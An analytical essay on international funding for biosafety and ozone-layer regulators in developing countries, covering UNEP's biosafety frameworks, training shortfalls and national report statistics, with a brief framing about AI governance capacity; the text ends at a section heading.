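# Building AI safety capacity in poorer states: lessons from biosafety and ozone funding

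## The two treaties and how to tell whether a regulator works

Capacity building is outside money, training and advice meant to leave a state able to do a task itself. Rich countries have paid for it on a large scale under two treaties that require governments to control a hazardous technology. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers genetically modified organisms, and the Montreal Protocol covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. More than 140 countries took part in each capacity-building programme, and the ozone programme has been running since 1991.

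Whether such programmes work is now a question for artificial intelligence too. A ministry or hospital in a poorer state that uses AI will usually rely on a system that a foreign company built, and will reach it through a paid connection. Its staff can ask the system questions and read the answers, but they can seldom see what data went into it, which safety tests the company ran, or what changed between versions. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, but examining a large model takes computing power and specialists that few of these governments have. When a UN scientific panel on AI published its first report in July 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, warned that where institutions, skills and data do not already exist, AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind" (United Nations, 2026). Governments importing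 modified seed in 2000 were in a similar position, because they had to make decisions about a product when its foreign developer held most of the knowledge.

### The Cartagena Protocol: a duty to decide

Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on 29 January 2000 as an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and it came into force on 11 September 2003. It covers living modified organisms (LMOs). The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) defines these as living organisms with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. In practice, these are mostly crops.

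The central procedure, "advance informed agreement", applies the first time an exporter ships a given LMO for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. The importing country's authority must first receive a written notice describing the organism, the genetic change, the intended use, any existing risk assessment and the organism's legal status in the exporting country. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving it, the authority must approve the import (with or without conditions), refuse it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for requested information do not count toward the 270. If the authority does not respond, its failure to do so does not count as consent.

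A government can decide despite scientific uncertainty, but it must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to carry out and pay for. The assessor takes each case separately and first identifies any new traits of the organism that could do harm. The assessor then estimates how likely the harm is where the organism will live and how bad it would be, combines the two into an overall risk, and advises whether that risk is acceptable or manageable.

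Grain for food, feed or processing is subject to a lighter procedure. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must inform the others within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, the treaty's public database. Each importing government may then decide under its own law whether to accept the crop. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide within 270 days, after a risk assessment.

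All of this requires an office that can receive and answer letters, so each Party (a state bound by the treaty) must pass the necessary laws, name a competent national authority, consult its public, act against illegal shipments, and publish its laws and final decisions in the Clearing-House. No article sets how many LMOs a country should admit. A government can comply whether it refuses or approves every application, provided it has assessed the risks. No single figure shows whether a Party complies, so an outsider has to look at how it makes decisions.

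### The Montreal Protocol: a ceiling with a date

With ozone there is such a figure. The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed on 16 September 1987, lists chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, once common in refrigerators and foams) and sets dated ceilings on how much of them each Party may produce and consume. "Consumption" has a technical meaning. For each group of chemicals it is the sum, over every substance in the group, of

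ozone-depleting potential × (production + imports − exports)

where the ozone-depleting potential is a weight for the damage that a kilogram does. A country that makes no CFCs, imports 120 tonnes of a CFC with a weight of 1 and re-exports 20 has a consumption of 100 tonnes. Most poor countries never had a CFC factory, so for them production drops out of the sum, and the regulator's job comes down largely to knowing and limiting what crosses the border.

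The amended treaty in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required rich countries to hold CFC consumption at its 1986 level, cut it to a quarter of that from 1994, and end it from 1996, except for uses the Parties agreed were essential. A developing country whose yearly consumption of the first listed chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms a head, known as an Article 5 country, had ten extra years to meet the cuts agreed in London in 1990. Its cuts for those chemicals start from its average consumption for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms a head, whichever is lower. Every Party must also license imports and exports of the listed chemicals and report its figures each year. In 2016 the Parties added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the list, which are refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

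### Who pays

Money for the Cartagena Protocol comes through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a multilateral fund that serves several environmental treaties. The Protocol's Parties propose guidance for the GEF to the conference of the wider biodiversity convention but do not run the fund, and biosafety competes for money with everything else the GEF supports. The Protocol's article on capacity building obliges Parties to cooperate and to take poorer members' needs "fully into account", but it does not specify how much anyone must pay or which types of cost they must cover. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006), the GEF allocated $59.4 million to biosafety between 1997, the year of its first pilot projects, and 2005.

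The Montreal Protocol has its own fund. *Article 10*, the treaty's financing clause, published by the Ozone Secretariat, requires the Multilateral Fund and any companion channels to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. Rich Parties contribute according to the UN scale of assessments, which also divides up the UN's own budget, and the money must be additional to other aid. Donors and recipients have balanced representation on the committee that oversees spending. If a developing country cannot make its required cuts because funding fell short, it may notify the Secretariat, and nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the Parties have met to consider the case.

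Ozone funding has been far larger. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts approved funding from 1991 to 2025 at $4.49 billion, an average of close to $130 million a year, against about $7 million a year for biosafety up to 2005. This comparison somewhat overstates ozone's advantage, because the Fund also paid to convert factories, an expense with no counterpart in biosafety. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the Parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds.

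### Five tests of a working regulator

Spending of this kind produces workshops, manuals and draft laws long before it produces a regulator, and it is easy to count these outputs and report them as a regulator. A working regulator is a public body that has legal powers, staff and a budget, makes decisions, enforces them, and keeps operating after outside funding ends. This definition gives five tests.

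1. Legal power. A law in force, as opposed to a draft, lets a named body demand information, refuse permission and punish breaches.
2. Staff and budget. People hold posts in that body, and it has money to run on.
3. Decisions taken. The body has said yes or no to real applications, with reasons, in reasonable time.
4. Enforcement. Someone checks whether importers and users obey those decisions, and something happens to those who do not.
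5. Survival. The first four still hold some years after the outside money stops.

An invented country, Tavoria, joins the Cartagena Protocol and receives a three-year grant. Consultants help the environment ministry write a Biosafety Act, and parliament passes it, creating a Biosafety Office that can refuse imports and fine offenders. The grant and the finance ministry pay for five officers, two of whom take a week-long course in risk assessment. Tavoria has passed the first two tests.

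In the second year, a seed company gives notice that it wants to ship insect-resistant maize. The Office acknowledges the letter on day 60, but the Act requires a committee of nine ministries to approve every decision. The agriculture ministry wants the maize, the environment ministry does not, and the health ministry sends a different official to each meeting. Day 270 passes without an answer, and the company gives up. Tavoria fails the third test because nobody weighed the risk and refused the seed, and an application for a harmless organism would also have gone unanswered.

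Farmers near the border are buying the same maize from traders in a neighbouring country that has approved it. Customs officers have no test kits and no instructions to check for it. The Office has heard about the trade but has never inspected a market or imposed a fine, so it fails the fourth test. When the grant ends, the finance ministry keeps one of the five posts and adds pesticide registration to that person's duties. The Act is still in force, and a visitor with a checklist in month eighteen would have found a law, an authority, a budget and trained staff.

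These tests are harder to apply to real cases. If no company ever applies to Tavoria, which could happen in a small market, the third test gives no result. The fifth is hard to apply to ozone because the Multilateral Fund has kept renewing its grants for the running costs of national ozone units, the small government offices that manage the work. A good outcome also does not prove that a regulator works. Once foreign factories stop making CFCs, imports fall even in a country whose ozone office does nothing.

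### What the evidence can bear

Most information about these programmes comes from people with a stake in them. Both treaties rely on governments to report on themselves. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, from the protocol's parent convention, the CBD, shows that these national reports have reached their fifth round under the protocol. The official who fills in the form may well work in the office it describes. Even truthful answers can mislead, since Tavoria could honestly tick every box about laws, authorities and training.

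Independent evaluators correct for some of this, though the funders and agencies commission them. The GEF Evaluation Office reports directly to the GEF Council, which ordered the biosafety evaluation in 2004 after critics had accused the GEF of favouring the biotechnology industry, or of opposing it. The evaluators visited eleven countries, telephoned people in eight more and read 38 finished national biosafety frameworks, the documents that set out a country's policy, laws and procedures for LMOs. They concluded that the main project had too little time and money for what it promised. Their criticism deserves more trust than their praise, since they had nothing obvious to gain by it. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran most of the biosafety projects, had its own evaluators assess fifteen of them in the UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected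 UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* (2012).

Publicity is even weaker evidence. The Multilateral Fund says in one paragraph that developing countries avoided 2.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, and in another that they avoided 51.1 billion over nearly the same years. Presumably the smaller figure reflects a single year's baseline and the larger one is a running total, but readers who saw only one figure would judge the achievement very differently depending on which one they saw.

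Neither programme had a control group, which limits even honest evaluation. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office, the GEF's biosafety money reached 142 countries, so hardly any similar countries went without it. The 2006 evaluators sorted the countries they studied by their initial experience with LMOs, then looked at how far each had come. This helps explain differences among funded countries but cannot show what they would have done without funding. For example, the evaluators concluded that GEF projects sped up ratification of the Protocol. That may be true, but a government keen to ratify would also have been quick to apply for a project.

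Evidence that does not depend on the regulator's word, or on the funder's, should therefore count for more. The best of it comes from atmospheric measurements, which can detect emissions that a questionnaire would miss. By the 2010s governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used in making foam, but measurements suggested that somebody was making it again. Chemistry World's *Surprise increase in trichlorofluoromethane emissions linked to east Asia* recounts that Montzka and colleagues called this "unreported new production". Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then combined readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how air moves, and traced a rise in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, to eastern mainland China.

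Air measurement also has gaps. The Chinese emissions explained only 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, and there are too few monitoring stations elsewhere to find the rest. In November 2026 the Parties discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree. Monitoring is therefore weakest over many of the countries that capacity building is meant to help. Air measurements also cannot show whether a regulator was negligent, corrupt or unaware.

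Measurements can also show that a problem persists even when countries comply with the treaty meant to solve it. The Montreal Protocol's definition of production leaves out chemicals that factories use up entirely as raw material for other products. Countries must report these quantities but need not limit them (Reimann et al., 2026), so every government involved could comply fully while the chemicals continue to escape. The same study projects that 3.6 percent of the amount produced will escape, against an earlier estimate of 0.5 percent, and that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

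Customs data are the next most reliable, because the exporting and importing countries each record a shipment. If one country records 40 tonnes of refrigerant leaving for a neighbour that reports 25 arriving, the difference comes from a mistake or smuggling. The check fails when traders mislabel the cylinders. It works less well for LMOs, since modified maize looks like any other maize, and the Cartagena Protocol's basic rule for grain shipments requires only a statement in the shipping papers that the grain "may contain" LMOs.

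Published decisions are the best available evidence of whether a biosafety regulator works. A decision in the Clearing-House names an organism and carries a date, and unless the approval is unconditional it must also give reasons. Anyone can count the days it took, and the applicant will notice if it is false. An empty page is harder to interpret. It may mean that nobody applied, that the authority decided but never uploaded the result, or that there is no functioning authority. The last is plausible. At their tenth meeting, the Protocol's Parties were still reminding one another, in CBD's *CP-10/2. Compliance*, to name a competent national authority and tell the Secretariat which one it was.

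## Drafting biosafety rules and training officials

Before a government can name a biosafety authority, it has to decide which ministry will house the authority, what the authority may refuse and how it will judge applications. The GEF paid for this work across most of the developing world through one large project, which UNEP ran from June 2001 to June 2007. The project's main output was national biosafety frameworks, which could still be drafts.

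UNEP had already tried the idea on a small scale. In 1997 the GEF's governing Council approved $2.7 million, or about $100,000 per country, to help 18 countries write frameworks in twelve months. The work took eighteen months, and most countries finished without passing the laws they had drafted. Julian Kinderlerer of the University of Sheffield evaluated the pilot. The GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation's *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005), the full draft of the evaluation published in 2006, reports that the resulting advice was to set realistic timetables and build regional centres of expertise.

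In November 2000 the Council approved $26.1 million for up to 100 countries, again giving each a small grant and eighteen months. It did not take up the regional centres. Later grants of $7.8 million brought in 30 more countries.

### What each country received

A government first signed a project document with UNEP, in effect a contract, and chose an agency to carry out the project. The agency consulted UNEP and hired a full-time national project coordinator. It also set up a coordinating committee, usually of 10 to 15 people. Most came from ministries such as agriculture, environment, health and trade, with one or two from universities, companies or farmers' and consumers' groups.

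The work then ran in three blocks of six months. First, consultants surveyed the country's uses of biotechnology, related laws, training programmes and any regional arrangements the country could join. Next, the coordinator turned the surveys into databases and held workshops where officials and interest groups discussed what the framework should contain. In the last six months, drafters wrote a policy, legal texts and risk assessment guidelines, which the coordinator published as the framework. Each country was also supposed to build a website to inform its public and to collect material for the Biosafety Clearing-House.

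The GEF budgeted between $91,500 and $220,000 a country for this work, with an average of $145,184, and governments added about half as much. Around $50,000 of each budget went to professional advice, which had to cover five stocktaking reports, help with drafting and a peer review. Another $20,000 was for involving the public, $15,000 for publicity and $15,000 for databases.

Some committees made good use of the process. Tajikistan's met every week for six months, and a different member gave a talk each time. But in nearly half the countries, the committee had a narrower membership than UNEP had advised. The health ministry was apparently missing in Niger and Senegal, and the agriculture ministry in Laos and Uganda. Omitting the agriculture ministry is odd when the rules cover crops, and any ministry left out is free to object later.

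UNEP gave little direct supervision. It began with four regional coordinators, one of whom was responsible for 39 countries, though not all of those had active projects at once. By the end of August 2005, the project team had never visited 23 of the 120 countries then taking part and had visited another 62 once. Otherwise, UNEP answered countries' questions by email and telephone, at regional workshops, and through a set of manuals its staff called the toolkit.

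Nobody had budgeted for the toolkit. The biosafety team wrote it because coordinators kept asking the same questions, and published it in five parts over nearly three years, while the countries were already at work. The GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation set the publication dates beside the progress of the country projects:

| Part of the toolkit | Published | Country projects already started | Of these, already finished |
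|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the project | December 2001 | 1 | 0 |
| Taking stock | May 2002 | 12 | 0 |
| Consultation and analysis | September 2003 | 99 | 0 |
| Writing the rules | September 2004 | 114 | 17 |
| Setting up the administration | November 2004 | 118 | 18 |

The first part explained how to run a project and hold consultations, but readers had to wait until the fourth part to learn what a biosafety framework consisted of. The delay was somewhat shorter than the dates suggest, because UNEP circulated drafts of the later parts in 2002 and 2003.

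### What the evaluators found in the drafts

The GEF's evaluators examined all this in mid-2005. Two evaluators spent a week on each country visit and typically interviewed 20 to 40 people, while each telephone review drew on only two to four people. Separately, the Free University of Amsterdam sent a questionnaire about the toolkit to 500 people in 30 countries, and 102 replied.

In the survey, 79 percent of respondents called the toolkit useful. But only one in five people replied, and most of them described themselves as well informed about it, so the sample probably leaned toward its users. On country visits, the evaluators met coordinators who were grateful for the toolkit and committee members who had seen it but rarely used it. About half the respondents wanted more guidance on illegal imports and on monitoring, inspection and enforcement. Respondents also complained of too little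 money, too few staff and poor coordination between ministries, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's summary of the survey and interviews.

Only three countries finished within the scheduled eighteen months. The 45 that had finished by August 2005 took 28 months on average, and those in Africa took 32. The evaluators expected a final average of 28 to 30 months. UNEP and the GEF had originally defined success as having laws, regulations or guidelines in place, but during the project they lowered the goal to a completed draft and left each parliament to decide whether to make it law.

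The drafts were strongest on the procedures that follow an exporter's application. Of the 38 frameworks the evaluators read, 92 percent dealt adequately with risk assessment and 87 percent with import decisions. Only 45 percent dealt adequately with accidental movements of LMOs across borders, and 34 percent with illegal ones. Some countries may have had suitable penalties in their criminal law, though the evaluators doubted it because the drafts did not mention any. Under a law with these gaps, a regulator could refuse a company's application but have no clear power to act against a trader who never applied.

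Surprisingly, the least experienced countries wrote some of the most elaborate laws. The evaluators looked closely at nine countries that said they had little activity involving LMOs. All nine had drafted comprehensive laws requiring more than one committee, including at least one of specialist scientists, and many of these committees were supposed to meet monthly. Yet most of the countries on which the evaluators collected information had too few scientists and too little equipment to support such committees. Guatemala borrowed much of its draft from Mexico, whose system had developed to coordinate more than 11 government bodies that already employed specialists. If a law requires every decision to rest on an assessment by a full scientific committee, and the country cannot fill that committee, an applicant or opponent can challenge any decision the authority makes.

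Countries had simpler options. A country that expected only food imports, for example, could have adopted the Protocol's own decision procedure as a stopgap and legislated more fully when it had something to regulate. But few people seem to have told governments this. In the evaluation, interviewees in 11 of 12 countries gave a low rating to the advice on interim measures.

The evaluators offered several explanations. Many coordinators believed that UNEP required a complete biosafety law. The project documents did not quite state this requirement, but the toolkit was written as if every country would draft a law. Some agencies may also have seen a new law as a chance to expand their powers. And UNEP's regional coordinators were mostly scientists, with no lawyer among them for a long time. In the pilot, by contrast, international experts in biosafety law had reviewed every draft. The pilot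 countries' laws were competently written, though at least one fitted local institutions so badly that the country had to start again.

A later evaluation, which UNEP received in 2016, rated quality more highly. The evaluators scored 37 frameworks and judged 23 of them moderately satisfactory or better, according to *Terminal Evaluation Review form* (Watts, 2017), a review of the evaluation for the GEF. They found no correlation between how much a country spent and the quality of its framework, possibly only because spending varied too little to matter, since every country in the sample spent between $100,000 and $200,000.

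### Why a short course does not produce an assessor

Annex III of the Protocol sets out the steps of a risk assessment, and a trainer can explain them in a morning, but carrying out an assessment takes specialists in several fields. One example is the insect-resistant maize in the invented country of Tavoria, where two officers had taken a week-long course. The maize carries a gene that makes it produce a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars. Someone with a background in molecular biology has to check whether the company has shown where the gene sits in the plant's DNA and how much of the protein ends up in the leaves, pollen and roots. An entomologist has to consider which other insects will eat it, including local species that do not live where the company ran its tests. An agronomist has to work out how far the pollen will travel and whether it will reach fields where farmers save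 their own seed.

The assessors must also advise on conditions, such as a minimum distance from other maize or strips of ordinary maize where caterpillars still vulnerable to the protein can breed. The strips slow the development of resistance in the pest population. These conditions have little effect if farmers with small plots cannot follow them, so the assessors need to know how people farm.

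Much of an assessor's skill is in noticing what a study could not have detected. Suppose the company feeds ordinary pollen to 20 ladybirds and modified pollen to another 20, and two die in the first group and six, three times as many, in the second. If the pollen made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that wide almost one time in four, so the company can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. A beginner could easily conclude that the pollen is harmless to ladybirds, whereas an experienced assessor would ask for a larger trial.

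Even after a perfect assessment, the government has to decide how much risk it will accept, and many of the countries in UNEP's project had not yet done so. Trainers are also hard to find. According to *Key elements in a strategic approach to capacity building*, biosafety draws on several scientific, technical and legal disciplines, and one trainer or institution is very unlikely to cover them all.

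UNEP held 16 regional and subregional training workshops between January 2002 and May 2004, which drew more than 800 participants. Most lasted three or four days, and most took no more than four people from each country. Six introduced risk assessment but gave participants no practice at it. The discussions did not distinguish a small, confined field trial from general planting, which calls for a much broader assessment. Participants did value the people they met. One who attended the workshop in Tanzania told the evaluators that it helped to know whom to contact in other countries when a question came up.

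National courses did not go much deeper. Most countries drafting a framework held a general introduction to risk assessment, as the project's designers had planned detailed training for later. The GEF also funded 12 larger projects, at $500,000 to $1 million each, to put frameworks into practice in countries that were further along. Most of these provided no more than a week of intensive training. Mexico was an exception and held two-week seminars, sometimes in laboratories. It budgeted $575,000 for risk assessment capacity, while Kenya had $180,000 for all training.

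Inspectors and customs officers received even less training. The regional workshops omitted or only touched on monitoring after release, goods in transit, and how to strengthen customs and quarantine services. Many governments sensibly planned to assign inspection to existing agencies, but only five of the frameworks that the evaluators read reported a systematic study of what those agencies would need to learn. Namibia trained its inspectors but then received no applications for them to practise on.

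Lack of practice is a problem for assessors too. They learn largely by handling cases, and in a small market the first case may come years after the course. The evaluators warned that officials in such countries might need substantial retraining when a case arrived. By then the trained person may have left. Much of the benefit of each country project went to its coordinator, so UNEP urged governments to keep coordinators in relevant jobs. It had little influence over whether governments did so.

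Governments could work around the shortage by relying on assessments from elsewhere. Under the Protocol, a government can look up another country's analysis of the same organism in the Clearing-House and judge how far it applies at home. In August 2005, however, only four countries had posted any risk assessments there. The workshops also gave little attention to how officials could best use foreign data.

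A study of biosafety training that looked beyond the GEF, *Internationally funded training in biotechnology and biosafety*, came to similar conclusions. Johnston, Monagle and Green (2008) and their colleagues at the United Nations University assessed the major foreign-funded programmes in developing countries over two years. An early tally from the university put spending on biosafety capacity since 1999 at about $157 million. GEF grants and recipient governments' contributions made up roughly 55 percent of this, and about 16 other agencies supplied the rest.

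University researchers concluded in a study that as many as 100 developing countries could not adequately manage and monitor modern biotechnology, Martin reported for the news site SciDev.Net. They called for more money, and for donors to find out what training each place needed. They also noted that few projects supported long-term training, according to a paper by the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity.

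By 2008 UNEP's project had already helped more than 100 countries, so a count of 100 unprepared ones suggests that a framework and some introductory workshops seldom left a country able to manage the technology by itself. The training may still have achieved something, because many of these countries had started with no biosafety system at all.

Funders and governments agreed fairly early on where training fell short. In its evaluation, the GEF Evaluation Office recommended longer training for specialists. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, donors and governments meeting in Lusaka in February 2007 named environmental risk assessment and monitoring after release as urgent priorities. The Convention also reported that another meeting proposed core contents for postgraduate courses and produced a form for every Party to list its training needs. The UN's Food and Agriculture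 Organization did run in-depth, hands-on courses in detecting modified organisms in six countries, including Kenya, Paraguay and Uganda, when governments asked for them.

The treaty's secretariat was still running risk assessment courses in 2019, when it brought officials together in Pretoria (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2019). Some repetition is normal, since staff leave and the science changes, but nearly two decades after the first workshops, countries had not taken over the training.

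### One model for every country

UNEP gave every country much the same package, which suited some far better than others. The evaluators rated 17 countries on their progress toward being able to carry out the Protocol. Six had made high progress, four medium and seven low. The countries that began with the most expertise had advanced the most.

They might have done so without help, so interviewees' opinions of the help are more telling. Interviewees in experienced countries generally found UNEP's advice adequate, and some welcomed its light supervision, but those in inexperienced countries rated the advice especially poorly. Email advice works for an official who knows what to ask, but one who has never seen an application may need somebody in the office for weeks, and UNEP's project had no money for that. Africa had the greatest needs and, in the early years, the least supervision per country.

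Regional cooperation could have spared the smallest states some of this work. A Caribbean or Pacific island that expects one application every few years has little reason to keep its own panel of geneticists and ecologists, and could share one with its neighbours. The GEF's strategy called harmonised rules crucial for controlling LMOs that cross borders. But the project's regional budget was about $2.1 million, 8 percent of the original grant, although the pilot's evaluation had recommended about $27 million for regional and global work. Three-quarters of the completed frameworks contained no discussion of regional matters.

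Only countries joining or hoping to join the European Union, such as Bulgaria and Croatia, harmonised their rules. They had to match EU rules to become members, so the incentive came from outside the project. Most other governments had not yet settled their own policy on LMOs and had little to harmonise. UNEP's staff thought countries would not seriously consider cooperation until they had a national framework. That is plausible, but it meant that each country designed its own committees and procedures before anyone asked whether it could share them.

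There were some early steps toward regional cooperation. The Pacific islands' regional environment body agreed to host a shared branch of the Clearing-House, and Dominica circulated a proposal for coordinating biosafety across the Caribbean. The 2016 evaluators doubted that regional cooperation had been much needed. They argued that it depends on bargains between governments, which workshops cannot create.

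### The case for the programme

UNEP and the GEF moved fast. Ordinary GEF projects took two to five years to develop and approve, but the GEF Council approved the money for this one ten months after governments adopted the Protocol. UNEP had its support system running by June 2001, seventeen months after adoption (the evaluators wrongly counted five) and more than two years before the treaty came into force. If the programme had been slower and more careful, many of the 142 countries that received GEF biosafety money would have had treaty duties and no help in meeting them.

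The evaluators claim that the GEF sped up ratification, based partly on 38 countries in the drafting project that had not joined the Protocol when their work began. By 2005, 26 of the 31 countries that had completed their frameworks had joined, compared with four of the seven still working on theirs. Several coordinators said they had spent much of their time persuading officials to ratify. But seven countries is a very small comparison group. Also, before receiving any money, each of the 38 governments had to sign a declaration that it intended to ratify, so the figures partly reflect governments keeping a promise the GEF had required.

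The Protocol gained its first 50 members in 43 months. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which was also controversial, took longer, but the Montreal Protocol took only 27 months and the Stockholm Convention on persistent chemical pollutants took 36.

The remaining argument for pooling is cost. The evaluators thought one pooled project was far less demanding than 100 separate ones, each with its own design, approval and management. They were probably right, though they did not estimate what separate projects would have cost. Still, pooling did not keep overheads low. The GEF initially bargained UNEP's fee down from the usual 9 percent to 3 percent, but Watts reported that 33 percent of GEF funds eventually went to administration across the original grant and its two extensions. The project also ran for six years instead of three and a half.

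The evaluators pointed out that a single project covering many countries could still have given weaker countries more help, if it had flexible budgets and enough professional staff. The World Bank managed two of the larger projects, in India and Colombia, and twice a year sent teams of specialists who left written recommendations. UNEP did not have the money to do that for 130 countries, but it could have done it for the few dozen that had no scientists to write the rules and nobody to ask for advice.

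## What became of the biosafety frameworks

After UNEP's drafting project closed in June 2007, it was up to each parliament whether its country's draft became law. Most of the evidence on what happened next comes from national reports, the questionnaires that Parties fill in every few years. Comparing rounds takes care because a different set of countries replies each time.

### From drafts to laws

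By the end of 2011, 143 of the 161 Parties had answered the second round of the questionnaire, which covers whether a country has introduced the legal and administrative measures it needs to carry out the Protocol. Of those 143, 36 percent had measures fully in place and 39 percent partly in place, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Monitoring and Reporting (Article 33)* (2012). Another 17 percent had only a draft, more than four years after the drafting project closed. Small island states were furthest behind, and 59 percent of those that replied had no regulatory framework in place.

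The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020) puts the share with full measures at 55 percent for the fourth round. More than half of the increase from 36 percent comes from a change in which countries the Convention's secretariat counted. Only 99 of 171 Parties had sent complete reports by the cut-off of 15 January 2020. The secretariat then left out countries with no earlier answer to compare, which reduced the sample for this question to 93.

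In the 2011 round, 44 of those 93 countries, or 47 percent, had full measures. By 2020 the number was 51, so the real gain was seven countries. About 50 other countries replied in 2011 but were missing from the later sample, and only eight of them had full measures when they replied. Governments without a law were evidently slower to file reports.

The regional shares for 2020 rest on small numbers of countries. All 18 countries in the mainly Western European group had full measures, as did 81 percent of those in Central and Eastern Europe, where many governments had to adopt EU rules anyway. The share was 30 percent in Africa (9 of 30 countries) and 8 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean (1 of 13).

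The fifth round of reports gives fuller information. *CPB*, the Biosafety Clearing-House's online tally of those reports, included 149 countries by 25 November 2026.

| | Second reports, 2011 | Fourth reports, January 2020 | Fifth reports, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries counted | 143 | 93 | 149 |
| Measures fully in place | 36% | 55% | 43% |
| Measures partly in place | 39% | 39% | 46% |
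| Only temporary measures, a draft or nothing | 25% | 6% | 11% |

The first and last columns are the fairest to compare, because more than 85 percent of Parties replied in both rounds. Over almost fifteen years, the number of countries with full measures rose from 52 to 64, and the number with only temporary measures, a draft or nothing fell from 36 to 16. Much of the progress was therefore modest, from a draft to something partly in force. The regional gap remained. About three in ten of the African countries that replied had full measures, the same share as in 2020, and only three of about 25 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean did.

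In December 2022, relying on the fourth reports, the Parties noted "with grave concern" that only about half of them had fully introduced the necessary measures (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Protocol (Article 35)*, 2022). In the fuller count of 2026, the share is below half.

A country can also tick "partly in place" when it has little more than laws on other subjects, such as plant quarantine or food safety, that happen to apply to some LMOs. Palau did so in its fifth report, citing other laws that bear indirectly on biosafety while it waited for legal advice on its own regulations.

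### Staff and money

Most countries now have biosafety staff. In the fourth reports, 94 percent had permanent staff, eight points more than the same countries had in the second round. Teams also seem to have grown. In 2011, 55 percent of the countries with staff had fewer than five people, compared with 35 percent in the fifth reports. Some of this growth may come from a change in wording. The newer form asks about "qualified" staff instead of permanent staff, so a government can presumably count scientists who spend much of their time on other work.

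In the fourth reports, 47 percent of governments called their biosafety staffing adequate. In the fifth, 38 percent of those with staff did, including only four African countries. About 37 African countries called their staffing inadequate.

Budgets look worse. In the fifth reports, 105 of 149 countries had some money for biosafety from the national budget. Thirty-eight governments said this money was adequate, but none of them was African and only one was in Latin America or the Caribbean. Officials who hope for another grant have a reason to call their funding inadequate, so these answers probably overstate the shortage somewhat. Still, if several African governments had enough money, it would be odd for none of them to say so.

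Outside money had meanwhile become harder to find. In the fourth round, 31 countries had raised funds beyond their regular budgets, 13 fewer than at the baseline, and about a third of them had raised less than $50,000. Several governments complained that GEF money was hard to get and that projects took too long to prepare. No country in Africa or in Latin America and the Caribbean said its capacity-building needs had been met.

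Nearly two decades after the drafting project ended, most countries still employ someone to work on biosafety. But some of those posts receive no national funding, and many of the others are in offices that consider themselves too small to do the work.

### Few applications, few decisions

A country can have a biosafety law and office without using either. In the fourth questionnaire, 19 countries, or 21 percent, reported that they had received an exporter's notice during the reporting period under advance informed agreement, the Protocol's procedure for first shipments. Fifteen countries, or 19 percent of those that answered the next question, had made a decision. Seven of the fifteen approved an import with conditions, two approved one without conditions and two refused.

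A shortage of applications explains the figures better than the idea that four in five regulators were idle or incapable. Nearly as many countries had made a decision as had received a notice, so most authorities with a case seem to have dealt with it, although some decisions could concern notices from an earlier period. The share of countries making decisions also fell furthest, by 41 percentage points, in the mostly Western European group, which has the best-equipped regulators. Part of that fall came from a change in the form, which used to ask about any past decision and now asked only about recent ones.

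Some governments receive no applications because they have closed the market, and no seed company will spend money on applying to them. One Party reported in 2011 that a ban on LMO imports had been in place since 2000 while it prepared a bill. Another said that because of a moratorium on releases, almost no LMOs crossed its borders.

But weak regulators can cause the shortage of applications. In 2011, 42 percent of countries, and 77 percent of small island states, had no rules for operating the notice procedure. A company choosing where to apply tends to avoid a country where nobody has clear authority to approve the application. Officials there then get no practice, so they are no better prepared for the next company. The figures also leave out trade that never reaches the regulator.

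Other measures of activity are more encouraging. In the fourth round, 61 percent of countries had carried out at least one risk assessment during the reporting period. The Clearing-House held 2,134 decisions on LMOs in January 2020, up from 650 eight years earlier, and the share with a risk assessment had risen from 79 to 96 percent. These totals include decisions on grain for food, feed and processing, which probably account for much of the growth, since so few countries had made decisions about planting.

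Risk assessments are very unevenly spread across countries. A quarter of the countries that assessed risks had done 100 or more assessments, while 29 percent had done fewer than ten. The share of African countries doing any assessments was the same as at the baseline, and in Latin America and the Caribbean it had fallen by 15 percentage points.

None of this shows whether authorities decide within a reasonable time. That would require the dates of every application and every decision. The official reviews have, if anything, moved away from measuring this. The Protocol's plan for 2011 to 2020 tracked how many Parties had received notices and how many had made import decisions. The indicators in the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* include neither. They cover the share of countries with measures, qualified staff and adequate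 budgets, among other things, so a country could score well without ever answering an application.

### Laboratories and the border

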